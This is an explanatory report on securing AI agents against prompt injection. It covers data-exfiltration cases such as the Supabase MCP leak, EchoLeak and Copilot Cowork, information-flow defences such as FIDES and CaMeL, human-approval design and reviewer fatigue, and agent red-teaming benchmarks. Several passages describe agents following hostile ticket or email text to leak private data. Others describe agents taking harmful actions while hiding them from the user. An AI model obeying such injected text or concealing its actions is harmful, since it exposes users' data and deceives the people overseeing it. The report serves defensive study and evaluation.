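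Willison thinks an agent's ability to send data out is usually the easiest part to remove. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. A prompt injection can still distort an answer, but it has fewer ways to send data out. Willison likes the setting because its restrictions do not rely on a model's judgment. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker.

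An agent that can connect only to a list of permitted addresses can still leak data. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had such a list, but it included Anthropic's own service. The security firm PromptArmor showed that an attacker with an account on that service could collect a user's files. Salesforce's agent could load images from a web domain that Salesforce had let expire, so researchers registered the domain and received the data. A buyer can check such a list by asking, for each address, whether a stranger could receive data there.

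The trifecta covers only data theft, a gap that Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers*. An injected instruction to cancel somebody's order, for example, does harm without sending anything to the attacker.

A more practical objection is that useful agents need all three capabilities. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar says that pilot projects have failed because their agents were too restricted to be useful. This is a fair objection to restricting agents, but it doesn't make the combination any safer.

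Anthropic disputes that a vendor has to remove anything. When it made auto mode the default in its coding agent, it published a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three current Claude models in auto mode. Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar suggested the post should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could recognise a malicious software package if a project's instructions tell the agent to install it. The earlier results for Claude Opus 5 support his caution, because its breach rate rose steeply when Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker. The 720 attempts covered 72 scenarios, so they are better evidence about those scenarios than about an attacker who keeps trying new ones.

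### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule that also covers harmful changes. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not work on its own. It needs supervision, by human approval or another reliable check.

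Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The developer could have it accept messages only from trusted senders, which removes A, or keep it away from real data and systems, which removes B. To restrict C, the developer could let it send only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. The support agent has to read real orders and tickets from strangers, and it replies to those strangers, so human review is the obvious choice. Under Meta's rule, the agent can therefore run only if the vendor keeps its second promise. The first promise doesn't remove C, because a read-only agent that sends email still communicates externally.

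Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent with A and C could do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without B can then act only where nothing important is at stake, such as a sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". The clarification addresses Willison's case, but the rule now depends on which systems are judged sensitive, and a vendor and a buyer may disagree about that.

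Meta also acknowledges that a design can follow the rule and still fail because a user approves a warning without thinking. It adds that the rule fits some agents badly, such as background agents, for which stopping for approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

### Why the risk belongs to the session

Let $P(t)$ be the properties that a tool $t$ gives an agent, chosen from A, B and C. A session with a set of tools $S$ has

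$$P(S) = \bigcup_{t \in S} P(t)$$

In the simplest reading, the ticket reader contributes A, the order lookup B and the email tool C. A reviewer who checks each tool separately could approve all three, even though a session that combines them has every property on Meta's list.

The Model Context Protocol maintainers therefore call risk "a property of the session, not of any single server". They cite a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code. Users often install servers from several publishers, and no publisher knows which other tools will be present. If the shop later gives its support agent a web search tool, that tool may create a new way for data to leave that the email review does not cover. Any assessment of the agent applies to one list of tools and has to be repeated when the list changes.

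The order of events matters too. Meta allows an agent to switch from one pair of properties to another within a session if the switch breaks the path from attacker to damage. For example, an agent could browse the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This resembles Dongol's proof, in which a monitor withdraws tools once the agent has read untrusted text.

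A new session is a fresh start only if the agent carries nothing harmful into it. McKerchar warns that an injection saved in an agent's memory comes back in every later session. If the support agent keeps notes on customers, it could read a hostile ticket on Monday, save part of it as a note, and follow that note on Tuesday while answering somebody else. The shop would have to treat the agent's memory as untrusted input, even in a session with no suspicious ticket.

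### Three published cases

In 2025 the security firm General Analysis demonstrated a leak at an imaginary support desk much like the shop's. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes how a developer asks the agent in the Cursor editor to list recent tickets. The agent reads them through Supabase's MCP server, using a role that bypasses row-level security, a database feature that restricts each user to certain rows. Text in one ticket redirects the agent, which reads private data and writes it into the ticket, where the attacker can see it. The agent had permission for each of these reads and writes.

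The demonstration undermined the assumption that row-level security would keep customers' data apart. Supabase replies in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that row-level security remains in force and that its server may run with higher privileges. That is accurate, but it does not help a customer whose agent has those privileges. Read-only mode would have blocked the write into the ticket, but Supabase calls prompt injection the "number one concern" even in that mode, because the agent can still disclose what it reads.

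Supabase added warnings to query results against following instructions in the data, and experimented with classifiers. It says these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. The company reported no customer leaks through its MCP server, and now advises customers never to connect agents to production data. The shop can't follow that advice because its agent needs real order data to answer customers.

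EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that got around a list of permitted addresses, also combined ordinary abilities to read a stranger's email, retrieve the user's private data and display an image. The attack needed no click from the user and, according to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak*, got past both Microsoft's injection classifier and a feature that removes links from Copilot's answers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that the security firm Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished its fix in May. There was no evidence of malicious use.

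The fix closed that path but not all similar ones. In June 2026, Varonis' *SearchLeak* described another chain in Copilot's enterprise search, which combined a prompt injection with two conventional web security flaws. One click by the user was enough to expose emails, login codes and company files. Microsoft has fixed this chain too.

The third case concerns human review directly. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot Cowork, an agent that works across a user's Microsoft 365 account, "asks for your permission before taking sensitive actions", such as sending an email. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found that the agent sent messages to the user's own account without approval, and that users had no setting to change this.

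Messages sent under the exception went only to the user, who already owned the data, but they could contain images from outside sites. The agent could also create links that opened the user's files without a login. When the user opened a message, loading an image could send those links to an attacker. The instructions for the attack came from a "skill", a file of reusable guidance that the user had added to the agent. The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials.

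PromptArmor reports no fix by Microsoft for this design. It suggests that administrators reduce users' file access or block downloads, although blocking downloads also prevents users from printing the files or opening them in Microsoft's desktop applications. The shop should ask its vendor whether any messages skip review, including internal notes and copies to staff, and what happens when somebody opens one.

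### Tracking where data came from

The trifecta and the Rule of Two restrict what a session can do, even when no private data moves towards an outsider. Data-flow tracking, also called information-flow control, follows the data and blocks only the calls that would send it somewhere it should not go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system of this kind that works in three steps.

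First, the software labels each piece of data by its source. The label records who may read the data and whether it is trusted, meaning that no outsider could have written it.

Next, the software carries the labels through the computation. If the agent combines $x$ and $y$ into $z$, then $z$ is untrusted if either source is. Only people who may read both sources may read the result:

$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

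FIDES gives a model's output the combined labels of everything the model read, because nobody can tell exactly which parts of the input the model used.

Finally, ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call. An action with consequences may go ahead only if the decision to take it rests on trusted data. Data $z$ may go to a set of recipients $Q$ only if all of them may read it:

$$Q \subseteq R(z)$$

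Suppose a customer called Ana wrote ticket 4471, and the database also holds an order from another customer, Ben. The labels would be as follows.

| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's email address, from her account record | Yes | Staff and Ana |
| Text of ticket 4471 | No | Staff and Ana |
| Ana's order | Yes | Staff and Ana |
| Ben's order | Yes | Staff and Ben |
| Reply based on the ticket and Ana's order | No | Staff and Ana |
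| Reply that also uses Ben's order | No | Staff only |

The first reply may go to Ana, but the second may not, because combining Ana's data with Ben's leaves only the staff as permitted readers. The result is the same whether a hostile ticket made the agent fetch Ben's order or the model confused two customers.

The rule about trusted decisions is harder to apply. Once the model has read Ana's ticket, its decision to send a reply is untrusted too, so a strict check would block every reply.

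### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025 reduce this problem by building on the dual LLM pattern, in which an isolated model without tools reads the untrusted text. CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, combines that pattern with a program written in advance, as in code-then-execute. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its sources and permitted readers (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). The tags limit where a value may go even if an injection has changed it.

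FIDES lets the main model choose its actions one at a time. If a tool result would add a more restrictive label to what the model has read, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The support agent could then call the email tool with Ana's address as the recipient and the variable as the message text. The policy can require that the decision to send and the recipient be trusted while accepting untrusted text.

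The main model still needs information about what Ana wants. A free-text answer from the isolated model would remain untrusted, but FIDES lets the main model query it with a fixed set of possible answers, such as delivery, return, fault or other. A hostile ticket can then influence only which of the four answers is returned, or two bits of information, and the shop can decide whether to accept that risk.

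Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo. With suitable policies, it stopped every injection attack in the benchmark. With the policy checks off, attacks succeeded against all the designs, including FIDES, so a vendor who advertises data-flow tracking should also show the policies. With the policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, hiding data from the model reduced completed tasks by 6.3%. Those models are old, so the task-completion figures may not hold for current ones. The security result depends much less on the model, because ordinary code makes the final decision.

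*The Framing Gap* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style separation on a small Llama model that summarised web pages. None of 210 attacks obtained the secret, and nine of ten ordinary summaries were satisfactory. The paper calls this a friendly case because the agent could plan its work without knowing what the page said. It notes that CaMeL's own evaluation found substantially larger losses on tasks where the content determines what to do next, as it does in many support tickets.

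### Missed flows and spreading labels

Data can influence an agent's behaviour without appearing in any of its outputs. Suppose the support agent checks a courier's website only when a parcel is late. The courier can infer from the visits that parcels are late, although the agent never told it so. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES does not prevent such leaks. Blocking them all would mean forbidding almost any outside action after the agent had read something confidential.

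*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related weakness in CaMeL, whose interpreter can leave a value labelled trusted even though untrusted data helped determine it. For example, a program might send a reply to the legal department if a ticket mentions a lawsuit and to the customer otherwise. If the ticket doesn't mention one, the recipient keeps its trusted label, although the ticket's wording determined the choice. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, inherits this flaw and also lets untrusted data decide which branch of a planned program runs. If one branch issues a refund, a customer may be able to trigger the refund without adding an instruction to the plan.

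*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES on 40 scenarios where untrusted data influenced the agent's choice of actions, and FIDES missed 23. It also flagged 94 of 140 harmless scenarios. The paper's own system, NeuroTaint, missed three of the 40 and flagged one of the 140. The comparison needs independent confirmation because NeuroTaint competes with FIDES, but the flows FIDES missed are consistent with the limits that Costa and colleagues describe.

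The false alarms are an example of label creep, in which restrictive labels spread to more and more of an agent's data. After a long session, almost everything may carry a label that blocks the next action. The 2026 survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* warns that label creep can make agents unusable unless developers find safe, automatic ways to relax labels.

Arranging agents differently only partly limits how far sensitive labels spread. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated groups of agents that shared a task and counted the tool calls affected by a sensitive label. Labels spread less when agents passed data directly to one another than when the data went through intermediaries. Using more agents also reduced the spread, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the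 square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents helped too. None of these designs stopped the spread. The simulation used no language models, and an affected call does not necessarily fail, so the results don't show how many customers would go without an answer.

Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced a tool call and drop the labels of the rest. In a test with a small Qwen model, *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels, while almost all the calls that carried out attacks kept theirs. No attack got past its policy on trusted data. But the method missed real flows in 3.9% of episodes, so a vendor who uses it to make an agent more useful gives up part of the guarantee that the labels provide.

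McKerchar wrote in 2026 that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or the dual LLM pattern, so buyers may not find either in available products. For the shop, the single-customer token is a simpler way to protect Ben's address from a leak, because the agent then has none of his data to label.

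## What does a human review step guarantee?

Under Meta's Rule of Two, the support agent may run only because a person checks its emails. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that 15 of 21 agent systems in production also ask a person for approval while the agent works.

The promise "sends nothing without human review" is true only if every email reaches a reviewer, the reviewer sees the email that will go out, and the software then sends only that email. A review step that meets all three conditions guarantees that a person approved each email, but not that the person would have noticed a problem. The evidence on whether reviewers notice problems is discouraging.

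### Actions that never reach a reviewer

The support agent must not be able to act without going through the approval step, so its scaffold must not hold the mail credential. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a design for enforcing and recording approvals, applies the same rule to an agent that merges code into a project's protected branch. Only an adapter, a program that checks for a recorded approval before it acts, holds the merge credential.

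Users also switch reviews off. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked for approval by default before it ran a command. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with these prompts turned off, and that 62% of users had at some point either turned them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

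*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 a demonstrated attack and 83 a weakness without demonstrated harm. Failures of user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, actions had run under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. People mostly post about things that went wrong, so these counts don't measure how often agents cause damage. They suggest that a review step is weak if its users can turn it off. The shop should ask whether its own staff can disable the email review, and whether anyone would notice if they did.

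### Tying an approval to one action

Online payments had a similar problem. European rules for remote payments require the bank to link the payer's authentication code to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either one invalidates the code.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies this rule to agents. Its criterion requires that an attacker who takes over the agent be unable to produce an approval, and that the approval commit to exactly the action that runs.

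A human review step is like the second factor in two-factor login, which helps only if an attacker who gets the first factor does not also get the second. Suppose a support agent asks "Send this?" in its own chat window and accepts "yes". An attacker who controls the agent also controls the question, and perhaps the answer.

The second part is effect binding, which ties an approval to the exact action and arguments. The software writes the tool call in a standard form $\Delta$ that includes every argument, and computes a short fingerprint $H(\Delta)$. Two different calls have different fingerprints for all practical purposes. Once a person has approved $\Delta$, a call $\Delta'$ may run under that approval only if

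$$H(\Delta') = H(\Delta)$$

If one letter of the recipient's address changes, the fingerprints no longer match and the email stays unsent.

Kodathala and colleagues break the criterion down into seven properties. The last column applies them to the shop.

| Property | What it requires | For the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent independence | Nothing the agent controls can read, produce or reuse an approval | The reviewer approves on a page that the agent cannot change |
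| Effect binding | Only the approved action runs, with the approved arguments | A new recipient or new wording needs a new approval |
| Freshness and single use | An approval expires and works once | One approval sends one email |
| Trusted rendering | Trusted code builds the display from the action itself, and different actions look different | The reviewer reads the actual recipients and text instead of the agent's summary |
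| Non-repudiation | An outsider can verify which action the approver's device signed | The shop can show later which email an employee's device approved |
| Scope integrity | A standing permission covers only actions within the limits the person approved | "Allow similar" does not extend to a new recipient |
| Flood resistance | The agent cannot win approval by asking many times | The software limits pending drafts and repeated requests |

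Non-repudiation is a weaker guarantee than it may seem, because the signature proves what the person saw only if the approval page displayed the action accurately. The signature comes from a passkey, a signing key kept on the approver's phone or computer, and the device signs the fingerprint without displaying the action. Even when all seven properties hold, a person can approve a harmful email that the page displays correctly.

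### An audit of ten runtimes

A vendor can build its approval step on a runtime, a software library that runs the agent and can pause it for a person's decision. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, testing nine and examining the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. One of the nine, smolagents, has no built-in approval feature. The table shows the eight approval features for which they could measure effect binding.

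| Runtime and version | Does only the approved action run? | Does an approval work only once? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | Yes | Partly |
| AutoGen 0.7.5, code approval | Yes | Yes |
| MCP Python SDK 2.3.0 | Yes | Not applicable |
| Google ADK 2.12.0 | Partly | Partly |
| LangGraph 1.2.15 | No | Partly |
| Agno 3.1.3 | No | Partly |
| Pydantic AI 2.56.0 | No | Partly |
| CrewAI 1.15.27, tool-call approval | No (low severity) | Yes |

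In the four failures, the arguments could still change after approval. Depending on the runtime, changing them required access to the paused run, control of its stored history, or another piece of code in the same program. Google's kit resisted altered confirmations, but not somebody who could write to its stored sessions. "Partly" in the last column means an action could run twice if somebody restored the run to an earlier state.

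The researchers could test seven runtimes for flood resistance, and none limited the number of approval requests. By their reading of the programming interfaces, no runtime produces a signed approval record that an outsider could check. Most also leave the display of approval requests to the vendor, which is a weakness because security researchers have found approval dialogs in released products that misrepresent the action.

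The audit covers each runtime's documented approval feature and leaves out Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Cursor. A careful vendor can close several of these gaps, and any of the results may change with the next release, so the shop should ask which runtime and version its vendor uses and what the vendor has added. Effect binding is achievable, since Google's payment protocol for agents and a Microsoft approval design already have it.

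The approval record should also include what the reviewer looked at. *Guarded Commits* points out that approval often happens in a system outside the agent's workflow, so the log may keep the outcome without the evidence behind it. An entry reading "approved, 10:42" would not show whether the shop's employee had seen the customer's ticket, the order and the whole draft. If the email later turned out to contain somebody else's address, the shop could not tell whether the reviewer had been careless or the screen had been misleading.

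### Results for a stricter approval step

Kodathala and colleagues also built a system with all seven properties, called Agent Step-Up (ASU). The agent sends its tool call to a gateway on a separate machine, which checks the call against a policy. If the policy requires approval, the gateway stores the call and gives the agent only a reference number. The user then opens an approval page on a phone. The gateway builds this page from the stored call and puts the agent's own explanation in a collapsed box marked as untrusted. If the user approves, the phone's passkey signs the fingerprint. The gateway runs the stored call once and refuses if the agent submits different arguments.

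The researchers used the protocol checker Tamarin to prove that an action needing approval runs only if the person approved that action. The proof assumes that the person decides from the trusted part of the page, that only the device's owner can register the first passkey, and that the approval page is honest. When they dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

Every approver in the experiments was either a language model or a simulation with an assumed rate of overlooking discrepancies, and no people took part. A buyer can therefore use the results to compare designs, but not to estimate how often an employee would catch an attack.

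Effect binding gave the clearest result. In four scenarios where an attacker tampered with the action after approval, the attack always succeeded when the approval covered only the session or run, and never succeeded against ASU.

ASU's trusted page helped when the agent lied about its actions. In tests based on AgentDojo, 54% of attacks succeeded when a simulated approver saw only the agent's description, and 3% succeeded when it saw ASU's page. This approver always compared the page with the task. A second simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on screen, and with that approver ASU's page did no better than the agent's description. Removing the explanation from the page cut the attack success rate to 5%. A vendor that displays the agent's reasons next to the "approve" button may be weakening the review.

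Kodathala and colleagues then used 15 current language models as approvers. The models refused 30% of attacks when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the trusted page. With the trusted page, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without those refusals, the rate for harmless requests would be about 2%.

Under ASU, repeated requests were still approved in 45% to 60% of trials despite the limits on them, though that range depends on the assumed error rates. ASU also cannot stop an action that the policy allows without human approval. Approving on a separate phone brought no measurable benefit over a trusted display on the agent's own machine, but the experiments could not have shown one because none let the attacker control the machine's display.

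### How carefully people review

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of the agent's permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most prompts concern safe commands. The same users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they don't agree to everything.

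Anthropic also tested human review directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue, where people stop reading because they see so many prompts. The testers worked in a test environment where nothing of their own was at risk, and Anthropic used the study to argue for its automated alternative. People protecting their own data may reject more dangerous commands, but the rate would have to be much higher for human review to count as a strong safeguard.

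People describe their own habits more favorably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 107 about permission requests. Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they checked more closely when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges.

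A review step that catches a share $c$ of successful attacks lowers the shop's maximum expected loss from $NpL$ to

$$Np(1-c)L$$

In the earlier illustration, 1,000 hostile tickets led to about 38 successful attacks with GPT-5.6 Sol. Reviewers who caught 13.6% of those would let about 33 through. Support staff reading short emails may well catch more than testers reading commands, and the shop could measure their catch rate by slipping bad drafts into the queue.

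### What the reviewer needs to see

Some bad actions look harmless even to a careful reviewer. Zhong and colleagues point out that approval prompts for coding agents show a command but not its effects. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. An instruction injected into a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks for approval to send that report to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. As in other cases of tool chaining, the problem lies in the earlier steps, which a conventional approval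 prompt doesn't show.

The researchers tested four displays on 80 volunteers, 20 per display. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960. The first display showed only a short description of the action, and the second added the exact arguments. The third added the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but stated their combined consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

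| Display | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| With exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| With instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| With combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. After adjustment, the best display lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with both the best display and the log.

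The volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions, and reviewers would probably approve a larger share in daily work. Half of the requests in the study were bad and the volunteers had reason to be suspicious, whereas a shop employee might review hundreds of honest replies before a bad one appears.

The best display also needs a trusted program that tracks where data came from. The researchers' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it blocked actions without asking anyone, malicious runs that caused harm fell from 52 to 6 of 120 with one agent and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs.

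For ticket 4471, a useful display would show the draft beside Ana's ticket and name which order each personal detail came from. An address in a draft looks normal, but a note that it came from Ben's order would give the reviewer a reason to stop.

### Rules that users write in advance

If people tire of prompts, they could decide in advance how to answer the ones that recur. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August with 113 people who did not work in software. Everyone supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group reviewed every action, and a second reviewed only the actions that a model passed on to them. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

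Writing rules made protection worse. The group that wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than the group asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points fewer than the group with the automated filter, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. People in every group reported a strong sense of control, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to how well a review step works.

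Yan's experiment cannot show why people with rules approved more. It used a single simulated day without real consequences, and its four categories may be too coarse for anybody to choose "never" with confidence. But 23 of 35 people chose "ask" even for private data, where "never" would have blocked only excessive actions, so the categories were not the whole problem.

A rule works as a limit only when it leaves no decision to a reviewer, as with a ban on emailing anyone but the ticket's author. Under a rule such as "Ask before emailing a new address", an employee with a queue of tickets decides whether the email is sent.

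### Fewer reviews in better places

Zhong and colleagues argue that users should review results instead of single commands. Their system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's file changes separate from the real files until the user reviews and accepts them together at the end, so the agent can work without a prompt for each change. YoloFS still prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes were still separate from the real files, so the user could reject them.

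People resist plans more than single commands, which also supports the idea. But asking less can let attacks bypass review. In a simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, 35% of attacks succeeded with prompts for every action, and 31% succeeded with prompts only for amounts and new payees. Most of the attacks in the second case used actions that no longer needed approval, which nearly cancelled the gain from less fatigue. Which policy did better also depended on the assumptions about fatigue.

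Past approvals are a poor guide to which approval prompts to remove. Salerno and colleagues warn that a person who keeps approving the same request may be tired of being asked rather than comfortable with the request, so software should not turn repeated approvals into a permanent permission.

The support agent's emails are already held as drafts for review, since a sent email cannot be taken back. To reduce the reviewers' workload, the vendor could let ordinary code send fixed replies, such as tracking links, without review, and have people check only messages that contain personal details or free text. This would probably improve the remaining reviews, but the vendor would have to state in its promise that fixed replies are not reviewed.

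### Automated approvers

An automated approver is a model that decides whether another model's action may go ahead. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without approval. Most other actions go to a classifier, which runs a quick check first and a slower one on anything the first flags as suspicious. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier's decision, and hides tool results because injected instructions usually arrive in them.

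In March this classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic said at the time that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

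By August, Anthropic had evidence that ordinary human review is seldom careful. Its 1,053 testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode stopped 800 that a tester had approved, and the testers stopped 6 that auto mode had allowed. Separately, the safety firm Apollo Research attacked auto mode's classifier with synthetic cases, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

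In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that an approver who reads only text often lacks the necessary information. The same build command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because its effect depends on a file it reads. They built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind, each paired with a safe task that had the same request and command. With Anthropic's auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without any approval. The test ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model and used a Chinese model as the agent, so the result is better evidence about approval from text than about Anthropic's product.

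Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project and shows the approver what changed. Harm fell to 7.8%, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins, compared with 61.8% for the same approver without this evidence. Caper can reverse only what happens inside its copy, and they did not test attackers who adapt to it. An email can't be tested this way, but its full text and recipients already show the approver most of what it will do.

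Wang and colleagues argue more broadly for keeping people involved. A user's request is often too vague to settle whether an action is acceptable, and the missing facts may be known only to the user. A model that judges actions can also be manipulated in the same ways as the model it guards. Hiding tool results from the classifier partly answers the second objection, but even a better classifier cannot supply facts it hasn't been given. The paper's other main argument, that the industry had not handed these decisions to models, rests on a survey from April 2026, before auto mode became a default.

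One compromise is to have a model refer doubtful actions to a person. In Yan's experiment, the model correctly referred all seven excessive actions, but people still approved 46.1% of them. A classifier in front of the shop's reviewers would therefore help most if it could block an email without referring it to them. Replacing the reviewers with the classifier might make customers safer, but the vendor could no longer call the agent human-reviewed.

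## What can a buyer learn by testing?

The shop can check its vendor's description of the support agent by inspecting the agent's configuration, trying a forbidden action directly, or having people attack the whole agent with hostile tickets (red-teaming). A vendor who says an agent "passed security testing" could mean any of these, and they support different claims.

### Inspecting, trying and attacking

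An inspection can cover every case at once. If the database's grants don't let the agent's role write to the orders table, rewording a query won't help an attacker. But the inspector has to trust that the software applies its settings, and Neon's connector, for example, ignored its own read-only permission.

A tester can check this directly by connecting to a copy of the database with the agent's credential and attempting a change. The test doesn't involve the model, so the tester needs no clever ticket, and the database should return the same result every time.

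Red-teaming can find problems that nobody thought to look for, such as a second credential in the scaffold. One successful attack disproves a claim that the agent "cannot" do something, but the claim could still be false after a hundred attacks fail.

| Claim about the support agent | Inspection | Direct test | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its database role cannot change orders | Nearly settles it, if the list of grants is complete | Confirms that the database applies the grants | Can find another route to the database |
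| No email leaves without approval | Shows which program holds the mail credential | Confirms that this program refuses an unapproved message | Can find messages that skip the review |
| A ticket cannot make it disclose another customer's order | Settles little if only the prompt forbids it | Confirms that the order tool refuses a lookup without the right token, if it uses tokens | Gives a success rate for the attacks tried |

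### Measuring effects instead of replies

A tester who reads only the agent's replies will miss many successful attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition in which most attacks counted only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, an assistant checking for urgent email marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of the summary, so the user saw an ordinary summary.

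Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. In roughly half of those, its reply also passed the test for concealment. The published success rate of 8.5% counts only the attempts that met both conditions, so a buyer who read it as the rate of harmful actions would underestimate that rate by about half.

The competition used ordinary programs to compare the agent's tool calls with the forbidden action. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) goes further and inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account after each run. It avoids using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

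For the support agent, the equivalent evidence is the database's change log, the mail server's record of sent messages and the firewall's connection log. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, similarly advises security teams to examine an agent's tools, permissions, memory and downstream effects as well as its responses.

### AgentDojo

Much of the published evidence on defences comes from AgentDojo, which simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Its first version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with each goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900. In each case, the attacker's instructions are placed where the agent will find them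 during the task, such as in an email.

AgentDojo gives each agent three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

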